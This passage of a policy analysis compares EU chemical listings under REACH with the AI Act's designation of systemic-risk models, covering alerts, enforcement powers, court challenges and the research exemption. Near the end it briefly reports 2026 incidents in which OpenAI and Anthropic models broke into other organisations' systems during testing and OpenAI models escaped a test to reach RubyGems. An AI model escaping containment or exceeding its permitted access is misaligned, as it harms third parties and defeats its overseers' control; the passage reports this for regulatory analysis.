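The panel could still have sent a qualified alert in confidence, because the implementing regulation does not include alerts in its list of what the secretariat must publish about the panel's work. That list includes the panel's rules of procedure, the conclusions of its hearings, and its opinions and recommendations. Even opinions can stay secret where publishing them would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. For chemicals, ECHA has to announce every dossier on its website, so the public knows about a proposal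 before a decision is made.

Secrecy is easier to justify for AI models than for chemicals. An alert might describe an unfixed security flaw in hospital networks, or name a company because of a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. But the Commission could publish the number of alerts it receives and closes without revealing such details. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether the panel has chosen not to use its main power or has used it without result.

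An alert might have changed very little in this case. The AI Office already knew about the OpenAI incident because the company had reported it. The Office was willing to add the panel's questions to its own, so the panel did not need the formal route for obtaining records, which requires a vote by a third of the members. If 31 experts had sent an alert on 9 October, the Office would have had two weeks to launch a measure or close the alert. A request for information under Article 91 counts as a measure, and the Office was sending such requests anyway.

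An alert would have been more useful after the companies had replied, when the panel could have used it to say that the answers were inadequate and to recommend an evaluation of the models. The Office could have refused, but it would have had to decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert. Without an alert, it has no deadline for assessing the replies.

The panel may also be unable to rely on a company's report next time. Herbosch, a member of the panel, argues that the law might not require companies to report future incidents of this kind. If companies stopped reporting them, the panel's warnings would matter more to the AI Office, but the panel would find it harder to learn about the incidents.

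### How quickly models change

By 6 December, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for 126 days and was assessing the companies' replies. The whole Article 59 procedure for chemicals, from the arrival of a dossier to the committee's agreement, must be completed within 135 days. The AI procedure had taken almost as long to reach the assessment stage, although it requires no long dossier and no committee agreement.

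The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, because it was using new powers for the first time, on incidents that predated them, and because the 135 days exclude the time governments spend preparing a dossier. But it does show that the two-week deadline is a poor guide to how long a whole case takes.

By the start of December, a little over four months after OpenAI confirmed the break-in, AISI had tested two OpenAI models more capable than Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the Commission opens a formal investigation in January, it will be examining the behaviour of models that OpenAI has already surpassed.

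Evidence about a chemical seldom goes out of date during an assessment, because the molecule does not change. The evidence on n-hexane still applied after fourteen years of work. An assessment of a leading AI model that took even two years could not be expected to describe what people were using by the end.

How much a slow decision matters depends on what the Commission is deciding. An investigation into the summer's incidents is partly about how OpenAI and Anthropic contain and test their models. The companies will use the same practices, or improved ones, on the next model, so the findings can still be useful after the original model is no longer in use. An evaluation of one model's hacking skills goes out of date much sooner.

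Frequent replacement of the models trained with the most compute matters least for designation, because providers have to notify the Commission of each new model above the compute threshold anyway. It is a bigger problem for models below the threshold. Suppose the panel took a month to prepare an alert about a small but very capable model, the Office took its two weeks, and the evaluation and decision took another three months. The designation would arrive after about four and a half months, roughly the time allowed under Article 59. If the company had released a successor in the meantime, the Commission might have to start again, because Article 52 provides for designating a model but does not specify how far the decision covers later versions.

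Open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's hacking tasks. If the Commission took four and a half months to reach a decision about a closed model with dangerous abilities, a downloadable model with similar abilities might be available by the time it finished. No later decision could recall the copies people had already downloaded. However, people can keep using a downloaded model after a new version comes out, so even a slow decision would apply to a model still in use.

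## What changes once a substance or model is designated

Listing a chemical mainly changes what its suppliers must tell other people, while designating an AI model changes how its developer must test, monitor and protect it.

### What the Candidate List requires at once

The duties depend on how a company sells the substance. A company that sells it on its own or in a mixture such as glue must update the safety data sheet, which covers hazards, handling and first aid for professional users.

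Different rules apply to finished objects, such as cables and chairs, which REACH calls "articles". If a listed substance makes up more than 0.1% of an article's weight, the supplier must tell business customers how to use the article safely. For a 50-gram bicycle grip, that threshold is 0.05 grams. Consumers get this information only if they ask, and the supplier has 45 days to answer.

Companies that make or import such articles must also notify ECHA within six months of the listing, according to the agency's February 2026 announcement, reposted by the trade site Recyclingportal. Article 7 of REACH limits this duty to companies whose articles contain more than a tonne of the substance a year in total. The deadline for n-hexane was 4 August 2026, but probably few companies had anything to report, because the solvent evaporates as glue dries. A separate EU law on waste also requires companies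 to tell ECHA about listed substances in the articles they produce, according to Coatings World's *ECHA adds five hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List* (2025).

None of these duties stops anyone from selling the substance. CHEM Trust's *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026) reports that companies can legally use 23 SVHCs in plastic that touches food. The EU's food safety authority had looked at all 23 and concluded that only the approval for melamine needed a review. That approval comes from food packaging rules, which a REACH listing does not override.

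### From candidate to permission

ECHA's *Prioritisation and Annex XIV recommendation* (2023) describes how the agency chooses, at least every two years, which candidate substances to recommend for the Authorisation List. Staff rank the substances by their hazards, the volumes on the market and the uses that authorisation would cover. They consult the Member State Committee and publish a draft for three months of comments. The committee gives an opinion on the draft, which needs only a majority, and ECHA sends a final recommendation to the Commission. The recommendation proposes a sunset date for each substance and a deadline for applications.

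The number of substances in each recommendation depends partly on how many applications ECHA's two scientific committees can handle. A substance left out of one round is considered again in the next, so a chemical can remain a candidate because officials are busy, without anyone having decided that it is safe enough.

The EU weighs a substance's risks against its continued use only after the identification stage, as the case of melamine shows. In November 2025 ECHA recommended melamine and three other substances for the Authorisation List, after industries that rely on melamine had raised concerns. Most melamine is used to make other chemicals, which does not require authorisation, but the remaining uses could still create a lot of work for companies. According to Indian Chemical News' *EU moves to tighten controls on four high-risk chemicals, including melamine* (2025), ECHA director Ofelia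 Bercaru called the balance between melamine's risks and its continued use "ultimately a policy decision" for the Commission and governments.

When ECHA recommended adding melamine to the Authorisation List, that list had 59 entries and the Candidate List had 253, according to Intertek's *ECHA Recommended Adding Four Substances in Annex XIV to EU REACH Regulation*. Substances stay on the Candidate List when they join the Authorisation List, so a little under a quarter of the candidates were on both. The Authorisation List also had 59 entries at the end of 2022, so it had not grown in almost three years.

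ECHA has meanwhile continued to prepare recommendations. Comments on its next draft closed on 2 May 2026, according to EcoMundo's *ECHA opens public consultation on its 13th draft recommendation*. That draft includes the flame retardant triphenyl phosphate, which ECHA added to the Candidate List in November 2024.

Each permission to use a substance after the sunset date is narrow. The European Commission's (2026) official notice of a decision from February 2026 lists the holder, the authorised use and the date when the review period expires. A competitor can rely on that permission only if it also covers the competitor's use. Applying costs about €200,000 per use on average, according to a survey of applicants cited in ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021). By 2021 nobody had applied to use almost half of the substances on the Authorisation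 List.

### Does listing alone make companies switch?

A company might replace a listed substance because its customers object, or because it expects to need permission later. For ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* (2020), the agency sent a survey to 554 companies and industry associations, and 96 companies answered. Thirty-six of them said that the authorisation process had largely brought about their switch. They could choose more than one answer when asked at which stage they had started:

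| Stage at which substitution started | Answers |
|---|---:|
| Early screening or analysis of regulatory options | 5 |
| Entry on the Candidate List | 12 |
| Recommendation for the Authorisation List | 10 |
| Entry on the Authorisation List | 13 |
| Applications for authorisation | 8 |

In about a third of the answers (17 of 48), the start came at the Candidate List stage or earlier. But ECHA had mainly contacted companies already affected by authorisation or a restriction, so the survey is of little use for judging substances that never got past the Candidate List. Of the answers about motives, 13% mentioned customer demand and only 2% mentioned financial benefits.

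Statistical studies avoid relying on what companies remember. ECHA's 2021 study used Swedish records of 97 substances from 1992 to 2016. All of them were on the Candidate List by the end, and 36 had moved to the Authorisation List. For those 36, ECHA estimated what would have happened without the move, using the other substances to build a comparison that had followed the same path beforehand. The average effect on the logarithm of volume was −0.528, which converts to a percentage as follows:

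1 − e^(−0.528) ≈ 0.41, or a 41% reduction

The 41% estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from 3% to 64%. The comparison substances were also on the Candidate List, so the estimate measures the added effect of the Authorisation List, not the effect of candidate listing alone.

A second part of the study did look at the Candidate List, comparing industrial releases of three listed substances or groups into wastewater with releases of unlisted chemicals. For the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane, releases fell by about 66% between 2011 and 2017 relative to a weighted mix of five other pollutants. This is the best evidence that listing alone has an effect, but it has several weaknesses. Releases can fall because a factory treats its wastewater better, even if it uses as much solvent as before. The gap began to open in the year before the date that ECHA used for the listing, so companies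 either acted early or were responding to something else. ECHA also thinks companies may have been reacting to the prospect of the solvent moving to the Authorisation List, which it later did.

The results for the other two groups were not reliable. Releases of nonylphenols seemed to fall by 74%, but the result failed a placebo test, which checks whether the method finds effects where there should be none. For octylphenols, ECHA could not build a comparison that matched the earlier releases.

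The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Effect of some legal interventions under REACH and CLP* (2019) plotted the volumes of 43 Authorisation List entries in four Nordic countries against the dates of each legal step. Volumes had fallen considerably, but the data could not show whether classification, candidate listing or authorisation mattered most. The fall may have been smaller elsewhere, according to the study, because the Nordic countries have long pushed companies to replace hazardous chemicals. The European Environment Agency's *Changes of market volumes of chemical subject to authorisation in 2010-2021* estimates that use of SVHCs in the EU fell by 4% a year from 2010, or by 14% if the calculation accounts for when authorisation became necessary.

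Listing may also influence what chemists invent. *Steering responsible innovation* (Biggi, 2024) found that patented chemical inventions became more novel and less toxic after the SVHC list appeared. The study used European patents from 1990 to 2016 and compared how affected and unaffected inventions changed over time (a difference-in-differences design). Patents are only indirect evidence of what factories use, though.

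Candidate listing probably persuades some companies to switch, but the strongest figures concern authorisation or a single solvent. The effect may also have weakened. The Swedish and wastewater data end in 2016 and 2017, when companies had good reason to think that a candidate substance might soon need authorisation. The Authorisation List has since stopped growing, so companies now have less reason to expect this.

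### What the upper tier requires of a developer

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using the model
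- record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities
- protect the model and the physical equipment it runs on against attacks, such as theft of its parameters

Being on the Candidate List creates no duties like the first two. It does not require a company that sells n-hexane to run new tests or make the solvent safer. Most of the information also goes to different people. Chemical suppliers have to warn their customers, while an AI developer reports incidents to officials. Customers can check a model's status on a list the Commission must publish, but Article 55 does not require the developer to warn them about what its tests found.

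Until there is a European technical standard, providers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice. Those that do not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Designation changes the most for a small open-source developer. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from much of the ordinary paperwork, such as documentation for the AI Office and for firms that build on the model. That exemption ends when a model enters the upper tier, so the developer would take on this paperwork as well as the four extra duties.

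### What the Commission can do to a provider

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission and its AI Office a series of powers over general-purpose models:

| Power | When officials can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | When they need them to check whether the provider follows the Act |
| Evaluate the model | To check compliance if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks in an upper-tier model |
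| Require measures to reduce a risk | After an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it | Where necessary and appropriate |

The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of an upper-tier model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter.

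The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, which could include the developer of a small but capable model. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure.

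A dangerous model could therefore be investigated and then banned from sale without first being put on a list. Putting a chemical on the Candidate List does not give any authority the power to ban its sale. Officials have to use authorisation or a separate restriction, which national authorities enforce with penalties set by each country.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the articles on classification, the four duties, alerts, the Commission's powers over models or the fines for their providers. Under the amendment, the Commission now assesses whether codes of practice cover the Article 55 duties, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. The AI Office must also receive adequate resources, but the amendment does not specify an amount.

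The larger change concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. This would normally include a chatbot running on its maker's own model. For these systems, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Articles 91 to 93 contain no comparable right to inspect a model developer's offices.

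A national authority that suspects a breach involving such a system can ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. The legislators were evidently willing to make the Office explain its decisions to national authorities, and they could have given the scientific panel the same right to an explanation when the Office closes an alert.

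### When an alert adds new duties

Most leading models are above the compute threshold, so their providers already have the Article 55 duties, although providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For a model already in the upper tier, an alert can only prompt an investigation, though the investigation may lead to changes to the model or its withdrawal.

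The provider of the model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, might have no Article 55 duties on the day of an alert and all four after a designation. The Act gives the provider no grace period, whereas companies have six months to notify ECHA about articles containing a listed chemical, and often years before they need permission to use the chemical.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model for systemic risks only if the model is already in the upper tier. An alert about a smaller model would be meant to show that it belongs there, so the Office could not run this evaluation before the model was designated. It could probably test the model as a compliance check instead, to find out whether the provider should have notified the Commission of it. Otherwise the Commission would have to base its designation on the company's documents and on tests by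 outsiders.

### How each status ends

REACH has no procedure for taking a substance off the Candidate List, since Article 59 covers only additions. Article 58 does require a substance to be removed from the Authorisation List if new information shows that it no longer meets the criteria in Article 57. Such removals should be rare, because only better evidence can justify them. A listing has no expiry date, unlike a company's permission to use the substance.

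Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it once six months have passed since the decision. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

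When reassessing a designated model, the Commission would do better to ask whether the model is still dangerous than whether it is still among the most capable. A provider might argue that its model has lost most of its business users, or that newer models are far more capable. The second argument would often be true after six months, and it fits the Act's comparative definition of high-impact capabilities. But a model that could break into a hospital's network in January can still do so in July if the hospital has not improved its security.

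This right covers models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). A provider whose model entered the upper tier by crossing the compute threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but the article gives it no right to a review every six months. Its model could also leave the tier if the Commission raised the threshold. Many providers may not use either route, since they can withdraw an old model and stop supporting it. The developer of an open-weight model has more reason to ask for a review, because copies of the model stay in use.

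## How companies challenge a designation

A company that wants to keep its chemical off the Candidate List has to stop the proposal before ECHA adopts it or persuade a court to annul the listing afterwards. Chemical companies have tried both and seldom succeeded. An AI provider has more chances to object before the Commission decides, but a court would probably defer to the Commission much as it defers to ECHA.

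### Comments, observers and votes

When Germany nominated melamine in August 2022, the producer LAT Nitrogen sent comments through its trade association on the last day of the consultation. It later complained in court that ECHA had not given it a proper hearing. The General Court (2025), the lower of the two EU courts that hear these cases, ruled that companies have a right to submit comments at the consultation stage but no wider right to be heard.

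ECHA disregards some comments even if they are accurate. It warns companies that it will not consider challenges to a substance's official classification, which the EU settles in a different procedure. The court accepted this as a way to stop companies from reopening a decision that officials have already made.

The evidence can also change after companies have commented. Germany answered some of the comments on melamine by adding a 2014 study of laying hens that had eaten contaminated feed. The companies wanted a chance to respond because they had not seen the study during the consultation. The court saw no need for a second consultation, because companies could then submit something new each time and delay the decision indefinitely. The study also mattered little, since melamine's effects on fish and aquatic invertebrates already looked serious.

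Companies can reach the Member State Committee through an accredited observer. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, brought an expert from the melamine producers to the committee's meeting in December 2022. The chair did not let the expert show slides, and the companies said the committee discussed only three of nine topics while the expert was present. The court found nothing wrong with this. Observers attend to answer members' questions and make brief points, and the chair may close a session at any time.

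Companies can also lobby the national governments, whose appointees vote on the listing. Lobbying carries its own risk of bias, but it may be a company's most promising route, provided that it persuades a government to vote against the listing rather than abstain. Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark and Hungary abstained on melamine. Austria explained in writing that it did not know what measure would follow the listing and that it thought melamine unsuitable for the Authorisation List. The producers argued that a vote with four abstentions could not be unanimous.

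The General Court disagreed because, under the committee's own rules, which follow the EU treaty's rule for votes among ministers, an abstention does not prevent unanimity. Austria knew this and could have voted no. Four governments had also abstained in 2017 when the committee agreed to add a new ground to the listing of bisphenol A, and that decision still counted as unanimous. A company therefore gains little from a government that has doubts but only abstains, and even a vote against only moves the decision to the Commission.

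### What judges will check

A company can ask the General Court to annul a listing. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law.

A company must first show that it is entitled to sue. A listing applies to everyone who sells the substance and is not addressed to any one company, so in a case brought by the Italian producer Polynt, the General Court (2015) had to consider whether the listing directly concerned the companies suing.

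Judges look for a "manifest error of assessment", a misuse of powers or officials clearly exceeding their authority. They do not decide for themselves whether the substance is dangerous. The General Court said in the melamine case that, to prove a manifest error, a company needs evidence strong enough to make the authority's findings implausible.

This test is hard to meet. If six sound studies suggested that a solvent damages nerves and four suggested that it does not, a company could persuade a judge that the four are better and still lose, because a reasonable scientist might prefer the six. The company would need to show that nobody could sensibly have reached ECHA's conclusion, or that ECHA had never considered the four.

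The usual justification for this deference is that the EU treaties give these scientific judgements to the authorities, and that judges are poorly placed to redo them. Fieldfisher, the law firm that represented Polynt, thinks the courts defer too much. It complains that EU judges have typically refused to call in outside experts, and suggests sending technical disputes to a board that includes scientists, like ECHA's existing Board of Appeal. The firm had just lost the case, but its point is fair, because a court without a toxicologist may miss an error that only a toxicologist would recognise.

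The test still requires officials to be able to show that they examined all the relevant facts "carefully and impartially". Judges check this more strictly than they check the scientific conclusion.

### Four challenges that failed

The Polynt case concerned two industrial chemicals, HHPA and MHHPA, that can cause respiratory allergies. ECHA listed them in December 2012, after the Netherlands proposed it, as being of equivalent concern to carcinogens and the other hazards named in Article 57. The companies argued that Article 57(f) did not cover such allergies, that the effects were not irreversible, and that neither workers nor consumers were exposed.

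The General Court dismissed the case, reasoning that information about exposure was irrelevant to a listing. In March 2017 the Court of Justice disagreed, finding that ECHA may consider how far existing safety measures limit people's exposure when it decides whether a harm is of equivalent concern. But the appeal failed because the General Court had also examined the companies' exposure data and found them inconclusive. Fieldfisher called the outcome "a denial of justice", since its clients had won the legal argument and could not appeal further.

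The ruling does not fit well with ECHA's practice of not sending a dossier to the committee when the only comments are about uses or exposure. That practice is right for a carcinogen, but for a substance proposed under Article 57(f), a company could argue that good exposure data are relevant to the second half of the test and that the committee should consider them.

PlasticsEurope, an association of plastics producers, challenged the listing of bisphenol A, a chemical used mainly to make polycarbonate plastic and epoxy resins. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had already listed it for harm to reproduction and for hormone disruption in people. In January 2018, ECHA added hormone disruption in wildlife as another reason, based largely on effects in fish and amphibians. PlasticsEurope objected that ECHA had ignored reliable studies, relied on weak ones and given more weight to those that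 supported its conclusion.

In *PlasticsEurope v ECHA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that ECHA does not have to include every study, particularly for one of the most studied substances in the world. But ECHA makes a manifest error if it wrongly disregards a reliable study that would have made its conclusion implausible. PlasticsEurope relied on four studies. ECHA had taken account of the relevant parts of two, at least indirectly, and the General Court had reviewed its reasons for treating the rest as irrelevant. ECHA could also use weaker studies, as long as it gave them less weight and used them to support findings from better ones. In 2019, the General Court dismissed a separate case that PlasticsEurope had brought over hormone disruption in people. That case also went to the Court of Justice.

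The Dutch subsidiary of the American company Chemours challenged the 2019 listing of GenX, a group of fluorinated chemicals that persist in the environment and move easily through water. Chemours argued that ECHA could not list a persistent substance without showing that it also builds up in living things. The Court of Justice (2023) held that the combinations of properties in Article 57(f) are only examples. Under Chemours' reading, authorities could not list other equally dangerous substances.

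Chemours also pointed out that the harm to laboratory animals was reversible. ECHA had accepted that the effects were reversible in standard tests, which last only 28 or 90 days, but concluded that the harm would not reverse if exposure never stopped, as could happen with a chemical in drinking water. The General Court had called this conclusion credible, and the Court of Justice found that the General Court had stayed within the limits of its review.

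The melamine producers made seven complaints, one of which alleged eight manifest errors. They argued, for example, that ECHA could not rely on how melamine behaves in the environment, because the EU's classification rules had no hazard class for that. The General Court answered that belonging to a hazard class is neither necessary nor sufficient for a substance to qualify under Article 57(f). The producers lost, and ECHA recommended melamine for the Authorisation List four months later.

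In these four cases, the companies mostly wanted the judges to read Article 57(f) narrowly or weigh the evidence differently. Judges interpret the law themselves and have read this article broadly, but they have left weighing the evidence to ECHA. By February 2020, every court case against an ECHA decision based on Article 57 had failed, according to ClientEarth's *Clarifications from the Court of Justice of the EU* (2020). ClientEarth is an environmental law group that later supported ECHA in court against PlasticsEurope and Chemours.

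### The coal tar pitch case

Companies have done better against the classifications that often come before a listing. In 2013 the Commission classified a type of coal tar pitch as very toxic to aquatic life, following a Dutch proposal. Pitch is a complex mixture, and nobody had suitable test results for the whole substance, so officials used a method that adds up its toxic constituents:

sum of (concentration of each constituent × its toxicity multiplier) ≥ 25%

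The multiplier is larger for more toxic constituents. Officials counted 16 constituents, which together made up 9.2% of the pitch. With the multipliers applied, the total was 14,521%, or 581 times the threshold.

The method assumes that all of these constituents dissolve in water, but pitch hardly dissolves. A background document attached to the opinion of ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment gave pitch's maximum solubility as 0.0014%, about 71,000 times lower than the 100% that the method assumes. A crude adjustment of the total by the same factor reduces it from 14,521% to about 0.2%, far below the threshold.

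The Spanish producer Bilbaína de Alquitranes and 17 other companies sued and won. The Commission appealed, arguing that the rules specified exactly what to calculate and that the toxicity figures for the constituents already took solubility into account. The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017). It held that the Commission could use the method but also had to consider other relevant facts, even if the rules did not mention them. Neither the Commission nor ECHA could show that anyone had considered the low solubility.

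The judges annulled the classification of pitch because officials had overlooked a fact in their own file that could have changed the result. They did not decide that pitch was harmless to fish, so the companies could win without producing better science than the Commission's. Several of the same companies, including Bilbaína, had lost a challenge to an SVHC listing in 2013, according to the Court of Justice (2014), so persistent lawyers alone do not explain their later success.

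Industry won again over titanium dioxide, a white pigment that the EU had classified as a suspected carcinogen in certain powder forms. Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling* reports that the General Court found that ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment had made a manifest error in accepting a study as reliable enough. The Court of Justice upheld the result in August 2025. The outcome seems to differ from that for bisphenol A because ECHA had used weak studies on bisphenol A to support stronger ones, whereas the committee had based its opinion on titanium dioxide on the study in question.

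Such wins are still uncommon. In January 2026 the tyre maker Goodyear and another company failed to overturn the classification of DAPD as harmful to fertility and the unborn child, according to Freyr Solutions' *European Union's General Court Upholds Reproductive Toxicant Classification of DAPD*. The EU had put DAPD in category 1B, which qualifies it for listing with almost no further scientific argument, so companies in that position have good reason to fight at the classification stage.

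### Time and temporary relief

In the five main cases, the General Court first ruled two to three years after the contested decision. Appeals in four of them ended four to just over five years after that decision.

A listing normally stays in force while a company challenges it. Companies can ask a court to suspend the listing, but this has gained them little time. In January 2010 the General Court's president provisionally suspended the listing of acrylamide while considering such a request, according to the court's judgment in *PPG and SNF v ECHA* (2015). The president refused the request 74 days later, and ECHA listed the substance.

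Even the pitch companies, which won in October 2015, had to wait until November 2017 for the annulment to take effect, because an EU regulation that the General Court annuls stays in force while an appeal is pending. They asked for a suspension in March 2016, a week before the classification was due to apply, but the vice-president of the Court of Justice refused it in July.

### An AI provider's options

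When the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations notifies the Commission, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. For example, a company might use 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that turns out no better than models trained with a tenth as many. It could send the Commission test results showing this.

The pitch case would help a provider argue that its model is weaker than its training compute suggests. Training compute is a proxy for capability, just as the sum of constituents was a proxy for toxicity, and the court said that the duty to examine relevant facts applies to the EU administration generally. The Commission could not just repeat the compute figure and ignore good evidence that the model was weak. But it could reasonably doubt the evidence, since a provider that wants to leave the upper tier has a strong incentive to run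 tests that understate what its model can do. Many providers may also hesitate to tell the Commission, and perhaps in time their investors, that an expensive model was a disappointment.

The provider of a model below the threshold has its main opportunity to challenge a designation while the Commission is considering it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before the authorities take an individual measure against them. The melamine producers could not rely on this right because a listing is a general measure. A designation concerns a particular model and its provider, so the provider should have this right, which is a clear advantage over a chemical company. According to the General Court, the right applies even where the rules for a procedure do not mention it.

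To respect that right, the Commission would have to disclose enough of its case for the provider to answer it. With the model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, for example, if the Commission relied on a hacking test, the provider could reply that the model had cheated or that the network had no defenders. If the Commission relied on the number of business users, the provider could correct the count. Hearing the provider would add some weeks to the procedure but catch mistakes that outside scientists cannot see.

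A provider can request a reassessment after six months, but this is a poor substitute for an appeal. The request must be based on new reasons, so the provider cannot use it to argue that the Commission was wrong from the start. The deadline for asking the General Court to annul a decision is about two months, so a provider that waits for the reassessment can no longer challenge the original designation in court.

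In court, a provider would at least have no difficulty showing that the designation concerned it. It would probably face the same standard of review as a chemical company, since the General Court has described that standard as suited to "a complex and evolving area of technology". Some arguments would still have a better chance than others:

| Argument | What happened in the chemical cases | Possible version for an AI model |
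|---|---|---|
| Officials weighed the evidence badly | PlasticsEurope lost over which studies to trust | The Commission preferred one hacking test to another |
| Officials overlooked a relevant fact | The pitch companies won over solubility | The Commission ignored tests showing that a model above the threshold is weak |
| Officials misread the law | Polynt was right about exposure data but still lost | Article 52(4) does not allow a designation after an alert about a model's tier |
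| Officials did not hear the company | The melamine producers lost because a listing is a general measure | The Commission designated a model without letting its provider reply |

The last argument is much stronger for an AI provider than it was for the melamine producers. The argument about weighing evidence is probably the weakest, because the criteria in Annex XIII give the Commission so much discretion that it would be hard to prove it had balanced them implausibly. A finding that training compute exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations would be easier to challenge, because judges check whether the facts behind a decision are accurate.

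The EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act also let the Commission designate particular companies' services for extra duties. The first judges to consider an AI designation may find rulings under those laws more useful than the chemical cases, because those designations also apply to named companies.

A court case would do little to help a provider with the designated model. The first ruling would take two or three years, and by then the provider would probably have replaced the model. Unless a judge suspended the designation, the provider would have to carry out the upper-tier duties in the meantime. A large developer might still sue to settle how the Commission must treat its later models, but a small one might find it cheaper to comply or withdraw the model.

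### Can a company challenge the alert itself?

A provider almost certainly cannot get a qualified alert annulled in court. EU courts can annul only acts meant to have legal effects on someone outside the body that adopts them. A qualified alert creates no duty for the provider, and the AI Office may close it without acting. The chemical cases follow the same pattern. LAT Nitrogen asked the court to annul ECHA's decision to list melamine, not the German dossier that had led to it.

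A provider could probably challenge a defective alert later, as part of a case against the designation. The melamine producers challenged the committee's rule on abstentions in this way, and the court examined the rule before upholding it. An AI provider could similarly argue that the scientific panel had counted silent members towards its majority of 31. But the argument might not help much, since the Commission can designate a model without an alert. If officials had done their own assessment and heard the provider, a judge could well decide that the panel's flawed vote had made no difference.

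Damage to the company's reputation is a harder problem. If the press learned that 31 scientists considered a model dangerous, customers might leave within days, and a court could not annul the alert even if it was wrong. The company could seek damages from the EU, but it would have to prove that the law was seriously breached and that the breach caused a loss. An honest scientific mistake would be unlikely to qualify as a serious breach, and the company might do better to sue the person who leaked the alert than the panel.

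The panel probably does not have to hear a provider before it sends an alert. The Charter gives people the right to be heard before a measure that would harm them, and the Commission respects that right if it hears the provider before designating the model. A provider's lawyers could argue that the right covers any proceedings "liable to culminate" in such a measure, and that the alert starts such proceedings. Even so, a hearing later in the same proceedings would normally satisfy the right.

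The panel may still want to ask the developer before it alerts the AI Office. The developer could quickly clear up a simple mistake, such as a test run on the wrong version of a model, and avoid an investigation. But the warning would also give the company time to lobby the panel's 60 members. If the panel suspected that a company was hiding something, it would have good reason to go to the AI Office first.

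### Does the research exemption cover testing?

More immediately, OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the AI Act's exemption for research activities covers the tests during which their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. If it does, the Commission may have no power to punish the companies for the break-ins.

The Commission interprets its powers broadly. It told the news site Tech Policy Press that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also reports that the Commission has faulted OpenAI for not filing a report that the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.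 This criticism implies that the Commission thinks the Act also applies to models inside the laboratory.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the Commission has the powers it needs, and thinks the AI Office mainly lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans make a narrower argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

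The opposing argument starts from the AI Act's focus on products that companies put on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation". The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which makes little sense for a model that is not yet on the market. Gori concludes only that lawyers have reached no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Constantin reports that other lawyers go further and say the exemption puts testing out of reach.

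Both sides have a point, and much may depend on the model. The Commission's case looks strongest when the model was already on sale or was being tested before a release. A company cannot sensibly assess a model's risks without testing it, so careless testing is evidence of a poor risk assessment. The case is weakest for an experimental model that the company never meant to sell. Such a model can do just as much damage if it escapes, which is a reason to change the law but does not prove that the law already covers it.

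Even if the exemption applies, it might not protect the companies completely. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice, which commits them to reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting cyber incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators check whether they have kept those commitments. The Commission could also use what it learns about the tests to examine how the companies manage the risks of models they do sell.

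If the dispute reaches the General Court, the judges will not have to defer to the Commission on whether the exemption covers a test, because that is a question about the meaning of the Act. This gives the companies an advantage that the chemical producers mostly lacked.

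## Independence of the experts and the risk of capture

Companies rarely win court challenges to a listing, so they have more to gain from influencing the people who decide on it. For chemicals, those people mostly work for national governments. Members of the AI panel serve in a personal capacity, but they depend on the Commission for their seats, support staff and any pay.

### Four forms of capture

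Capture happens when a public body comes to serve a narrow interest, usually that of the companies it oversees, instead of the public. Nobody has to take a bribe. The main forms are:

- pressure on members, such as a minister telling an official how to vote, or an expert hoping for a job with the company under review
- dependence on the industry's data, which gives companies influence over what regulators know
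- control of the agenda, which can keep an awkward subject from ever reaching a vote
- a shared outlook, which can leave nobody to question a weak argument

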